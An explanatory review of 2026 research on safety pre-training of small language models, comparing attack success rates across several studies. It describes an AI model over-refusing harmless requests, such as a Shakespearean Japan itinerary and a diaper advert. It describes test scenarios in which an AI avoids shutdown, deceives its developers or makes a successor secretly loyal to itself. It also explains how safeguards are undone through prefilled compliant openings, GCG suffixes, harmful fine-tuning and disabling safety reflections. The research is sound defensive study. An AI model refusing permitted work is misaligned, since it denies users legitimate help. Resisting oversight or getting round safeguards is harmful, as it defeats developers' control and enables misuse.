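The team also inserted a special warning tag at random points in harmful text, and never in safe text. A modified way of generating text, called SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations and at each step discards the half that are most likely, according to the model, to be followed by the tag. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can generate text in the ordinary way instead, so results with SafeBeam are a poor guide to what a misuser could get.

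### A test that needs no instruction following

Most safety tests give a model a harmful request and check whether it complies. A base model can do well on such a test by rambling. The SafeLM team therefore converted harmful requests into the openings of harmful texts and let the model continue them. Converted the same way, a harmless request like "teach me how to bake bread" would become "To bake a loaf of bread, start by mixing". Poor instruction following offers no protection on this test, because the model only has to continue a text.

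The attack success rate, which is the share of openings for which a model produced harmful text, was 44% for a base model trained on ordinary data and 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

The 44% figure is evidence against relying on poor instruction following for protection. The ordinary model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and it produced harmful text without demonstrations or fine-tuning. But a harmful continuation may still be wrong or useless, and a model this small probably makes many mistakes.

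The fall to 11% shows that the choice of pre-training data can make a base model less likely to write harmful text, before any post-training. It does not show how the model would respond to someone who adds demonstrations or generates many outputs for each opening.

### What harmless fine-tuning revealed

The team next gave its models the same instruction tuning, in which about a tenth of the examples taught refusal. It then tested them with direct harmful requests from four standard benchmarks. All the models had attack success rates near zero, including the one pre-trained on ordinary web text.

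This result offers limited reassurance, because safety-training data contains many requests like those in the benchmarks and a model can pass by learning to refuse them. After such training, the test could no longer distinguish a model that was unlikely to write harmful text from one that had only learned to refuse that kind of request.

To separate them, the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless grade-school maths problems, and repeated the test.

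| Pre-training data | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Score-0 pages, rewritten pages and refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| All of these and the articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| All of these and the warning tags | about 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model slightly less safe than training on everything. The team attributes this to the model never seeing harmful text and so not learning how to respond to it. The result is consistent with the finding that filtering removes knowledge, because the attack success rate measures whether a model goes along with a request, which it can do while knowing very little about the subject.

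The tags helped much more when the team added them during pre-training. When the team trained a model on ordinary data and added the tags only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after maths fine-tuning was about 30%.

These figures matter most to a company that fine-tunes an open model for a harmless purpose and wants it to keep refusing harmful requests. They are less informative about a misuser who starts from the base model, because that person would skip the safety training that came before the maths. A test closer to that case would be to fine-tune the safety-pretrained base model on a thousand recipes and travel plans, with no refusals among them, and then send it harmful requests.

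### When to add the safety data

Several of the same researchers then tested whether it matters when a model first sees this material during pre-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, a model saw only safe pages.

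With ordinary text generation, the base models that began seeing the safety data after 20% or 60% of pre-training were the safest. The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe, which agrees with the earlier result. After maths fine-tuning, introducing the safety data at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, introducing it from the start worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.

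Sam and colleagues hypothesise that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has learned general language and facts. Their design does not separate the timing of safety training from its quantity, since a model that starts earlier sees more safety data. They argue that quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because more safety data did not consistently make a model safer.

They also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply when added to a request. Starting the safety data partway through pre-training made the models much more resistant, but only with SafeBeam. With ordinary generation, which is the relevant case for an open model, the timing made no noticeable difference.

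### Safety labels throughout the text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tried to teach a model to check text for safety as it writes. They split each pre-training document into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category of harm. They inserted this label, which they call a safety reflection, straight after the segment. After an unsafe label they also added an end-of-text marker, so that the model would learn to stop there.

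On the SafeLM team's completion test, the baseline, a base model without reflections, had an attack success rate of 9.89%, and the base model with reflections had a rate of 2.92%. A second version, which added short hints about how each segment leads to the next, had a rate of 1.01%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the SafeLM team's. Li and colleagues' untreated baseline had a lower rate of harmful continuations (9.89%) than the SafeLM team's safety-pretrained model (11%) or ordinary model (44%), but the two teams trained their models differently and may have judged the outputs differently. Li and colleagues used 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages already filtered for quality. The SafeLM team used about six times as much text, from a wider mix that included programming and maths. A model with less training may write more incoherent continuations,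 which a judge would be less likely to count as harmful. Each team's figures support a comparison between its own models, and in both cases the change in training data reduced harmful continuations to a third or less of the baseline rate.

The reflections were much less useful when models had seen them only in pre-training. Li and colleagues varied whether models saw reflections in pre-training, in post-training, or in both. They gave the models safety training, then made harmful requests and supplied the first 20 characters of a compliant answer for the models to continue.

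| Where the model saw reflections | Harmful requests it complied with |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pre-training only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Using reflections only in pre-training gave no protection after ordinary post-training. Most of the benefit came from post-training, and pre-training added to it. SafeLM complied with 60.9% of the requests in the same test, barely fewer than the model without reflections. A 20-character opening was therefore enough to undo most of what SafeLM had learned in pre-training and safety training.

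A person with the weights can get around reflections even more simply, by preventing the model from generating them. Li and colleagues designed their method for closed models, where the developer controls how the model generates text, and they acknowledge that users of an open model can freely change how it does so.

### Text about AI

The experiments described so far concern harmful requests from people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied whether pre-training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes the model behave badly itself. The study is more relevant to the claim about a model's own goals than to misuse, but it is a careful test of how far pre-training text can shape behaviour.

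Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic text, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems resist temptations such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving their developers. For another, they added a similar amount of text in which the AI gives in. A third model was trained on almost no text about AI.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The prompt described the base model as an AI assistant. On the scenarios that matched the synthetic texts, the model trained on unaltered data chose the bad option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model whose training data contained little about AI, 9% for the one trained on texts about well-behaved AI, and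 51% for the one trained on texts about badly behaved AI.

A model choosing at random between the two options would have picked the bad one half the time. The unaltered model picked it 45% of the time, which is only weak evidence that ordinary web text gives a model bad intentions. The fall to 9% is harder to dismiss. The model could have learned particular answers from the thousands of documents that Tice and colleagues had written for each of these scenarios, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which they wrote none.

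All the models then had the same post-training. With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on unaltered data chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on the good examples. Adding the examples late also worked. When the team trained a finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them synthetic, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples had been included throughout.

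None of this measures whether the model would help a criminal. The results hint that a model's own conduct and its willingness to assist misuse are fairly separate. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices slightly more often after post-training, whose safety examples were mostly about misuse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two kinds of safety data. If training against misuse does not reliably improve an AI's own conduct, text about good conduct may do little to prevent misuse.

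### Passing safety to other models

Safety pre-training is expensive because a developer has to train the model from scratch. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to copy the result into existing models. They used SafeLM as a teacher and SmolLM2, an ordinary base model of the same size and design, as the student. The student wrote continuations of prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and the researchers trained it to predict each next token more as SafeLM would:

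$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\hat{y}}\left[\sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, q_l)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $\hat{y}$ is the student's own continuation. At each position $l$, $p_l$ is the student's probability distribution over the next token and $q_l$ is the teacher's. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. The student also trained on ordinary instructions and safety examples so it would remain useful.

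The table shows average attack success rates on four benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning on grade-school maths.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| SmolLM2 with safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| SmolLM2, trained on SafeLM's own continuations | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SmolLM2, corrected by SafeLM on its own continuations | 0.16% | 5.16% |

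The first two rows are another group's test of the SafeLM team's main claim, and they support it. The last two suggest that copying a safe model's outputs is not enough to teach safe behaviour. Shang and colleagues argue that a student model needs corrections at the points where it would go wrong, and that a safe teacher's text seldom includes those points.

The method also worked on larger models from a different family, though less well. After maths fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 11.86% with SafeLM as the teacher and 16.66% with ordinary safety training. For Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 11.57% and 18.74%. SafeLM was the only safety-pretrained teacher tested, so another might transfer more or less safety.

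In a further experiment, the teacher was a base model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. The student, Zephyr 7B, had been trained on data without this filtering. After training with the teacher, the student scored 31.3% on a biology quiz, and 32.0% after further fine-tuning on maths. An ordinary unlearning method lowered the score to 28.1%, but the same fine-tuning raised it to 36.3%. The maths data contained no biology, so these results do not show whether the student would resist attempts to teach it biology.

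### Tendency and knowledge

The most serious objection to relying on taught behaviour in an open model is that someone can undo it using only examples of a model complying, because the model still has the underlying knowledge. Restoring biology knowledge that was filtered out of the training data requires finding documents that contain it, and in the most extensive filtering experiment the models resisted fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of such text.

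*Safety Pretraining* makes a very similar argument against safety training in post-training. Its central claim is that "alignment is not unlearning", meaning that training a finished model to refuse redirects its harmful capabilities without removing them. But the SafeLM team deliberately kept the facts when it rewrote harmful pages, so its model still learned them, though perhaps in a more responsible setting.

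Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning SafeLM on 330 harmful requests with compliant answers. They mixed in a few examples from the model's original post-training to help it keep refusing. Its attack success rate on other harmful requests still rose above 75%, as did that of their ordinary baseline. Even with SafeBeam, SafeLM's rate was above 60%.

Their own model did well under the same conditions, with a rate of 7%, but this depended on mixing in those examples and on changing the prompt format to make the model start with a reflection. When they removed both, as any user of an open model could, the rate rose to 79.5%. Without either measure, even fine-tuning on harmless maths raised the rate from zero to 20.75%. They concluded that protecting models whose users control the fine-tuning remains an open problem.

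Shang and colleagues' results are somewhat more favourable to SafeLM. They replaced part of the maths data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on similar questions. SafeLM's attack success rate was 23.2% when 20% of the data was harmful and 40.8% when 40% was. SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training reached 57.4% when 10% of the data was harmful. SafeLM's pre-training therefore slowed the damage, at least when most of the fine-tuning data was harmless, but someone misusing the model has no reason to include harmless data. The student that had learned from SafeLM no longer did better than ordinary safety training once 20% of the data was harmful.

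A model can sometimes work out information that its developer removed from the training data, which blurs the contrast between knowledge and tendency. Li and colleagues studied this using invented drugs and effects. Knowing that a particular drug causes heart failure is a useful warning, so they counted the model's output as harmful only when it named a drug in answer to a request for one that causes heart failure. They removed every text that went from an effect to a drug, trained a small model on the rest, and added refusals in post-training. The model could still reverse the facts it had learned, and it gave the harmful information in 30.6% of cases when they supplied the start of an answer and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning.

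Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. With reflections, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy was 75.0%. In this setting, changing a model's tendencies gave a better compromise than removing more knowledge. However, the models had only 135 million parameters, and the researchers did not test the effect of a user fine-tuning them on harmful answers in this comparison.

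To counter fraud or hate speech in pre-training, a developer has to change the model's tendencies. A casual user who types the start of an abusive message into a safety-pretrained base model would get less help than from an ordinary one, but someone who fine-tunes the model on a few hundred abusive messages probably would not notice the difference.

### Needless refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. The SafeLM team tested for this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and concluded that safety pre-training did not make the model less helpful.

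Li and colleagues found otherwise when they gave SafeLM ordinary requests. They rated 88.7% of its replies as helpful, compared with 93.7% for their baseline and 96.0% for their own model. SafeLM refused to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that this was culturally inappropriate, and refused to help advertise a diaper. It scored 13.1% on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, compared with 27.4% for the baseline. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive refusal, but the two models also had different instruction-tuning data, which could explain part of the gap.

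Sam and colleagues' results suggest that safety data itself need not make models refuse harmless requests. With ordinary generation, models trained on it earlier complied with slightly more harmless requests, while SafeBeam made those models refuse slightly more often.

Studies also disagree about whether safety training reduces general ability. In Shang and colleagues' tests, SafeLM scored 26.6% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6%. They take this as a sign that safety pre-training can make a model less useful. The SafeLM team found no such loss when it compared its model with one it had trained on ordinary web text. Sam and colleagues likewise found that starting the safety data earlier did not lower average scores, which ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%. SmolLM2's higher score may therefore come from other differences in its training. Tice and colleagues,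 however, found that adding examples of good conduct lowered average scores by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Small models and light post-training

SafeLM barely beats guessing on a general knowledge exam, so it has little dangerous expertise. Its low attack success rates are therefore some evidence of how readily it writes harmful text, but very weak evidence of how a knowledgeable model would behave after the same training. The largest models in any of these experiments had about 8 billion parameters, but those models learned from SafeLM and had no safety data in their own pre-training.

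Li and colleagues trained models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters and found that including reflections in both pre-training and post-training helped at every size. But among models trained on reflections only in post-training, the larger ones were better at recognising harmful text. A much larger model might learn most of what it needs in post-training, and adding reflections to pre-training would then help less.

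The post-training in these experiments was also light by current standards. Li and colleagues used only half of their instruction-tuning data because they worried that a longer stage could hide the effects of pre-training. Tice and colleagues went further, using about 4 billion tokens of instruction tuning and then preference tuning on 270,000 pairs of answers. The effect of their synthetic texts survived. However, they did not use reinforcement learning on maths or programming tasks, which is now a large part of training reasoning models. It is unknown whether a tendency from pre-training would last through that. In any case, the developer of an open base model does not choose the post-training that others apply to it.
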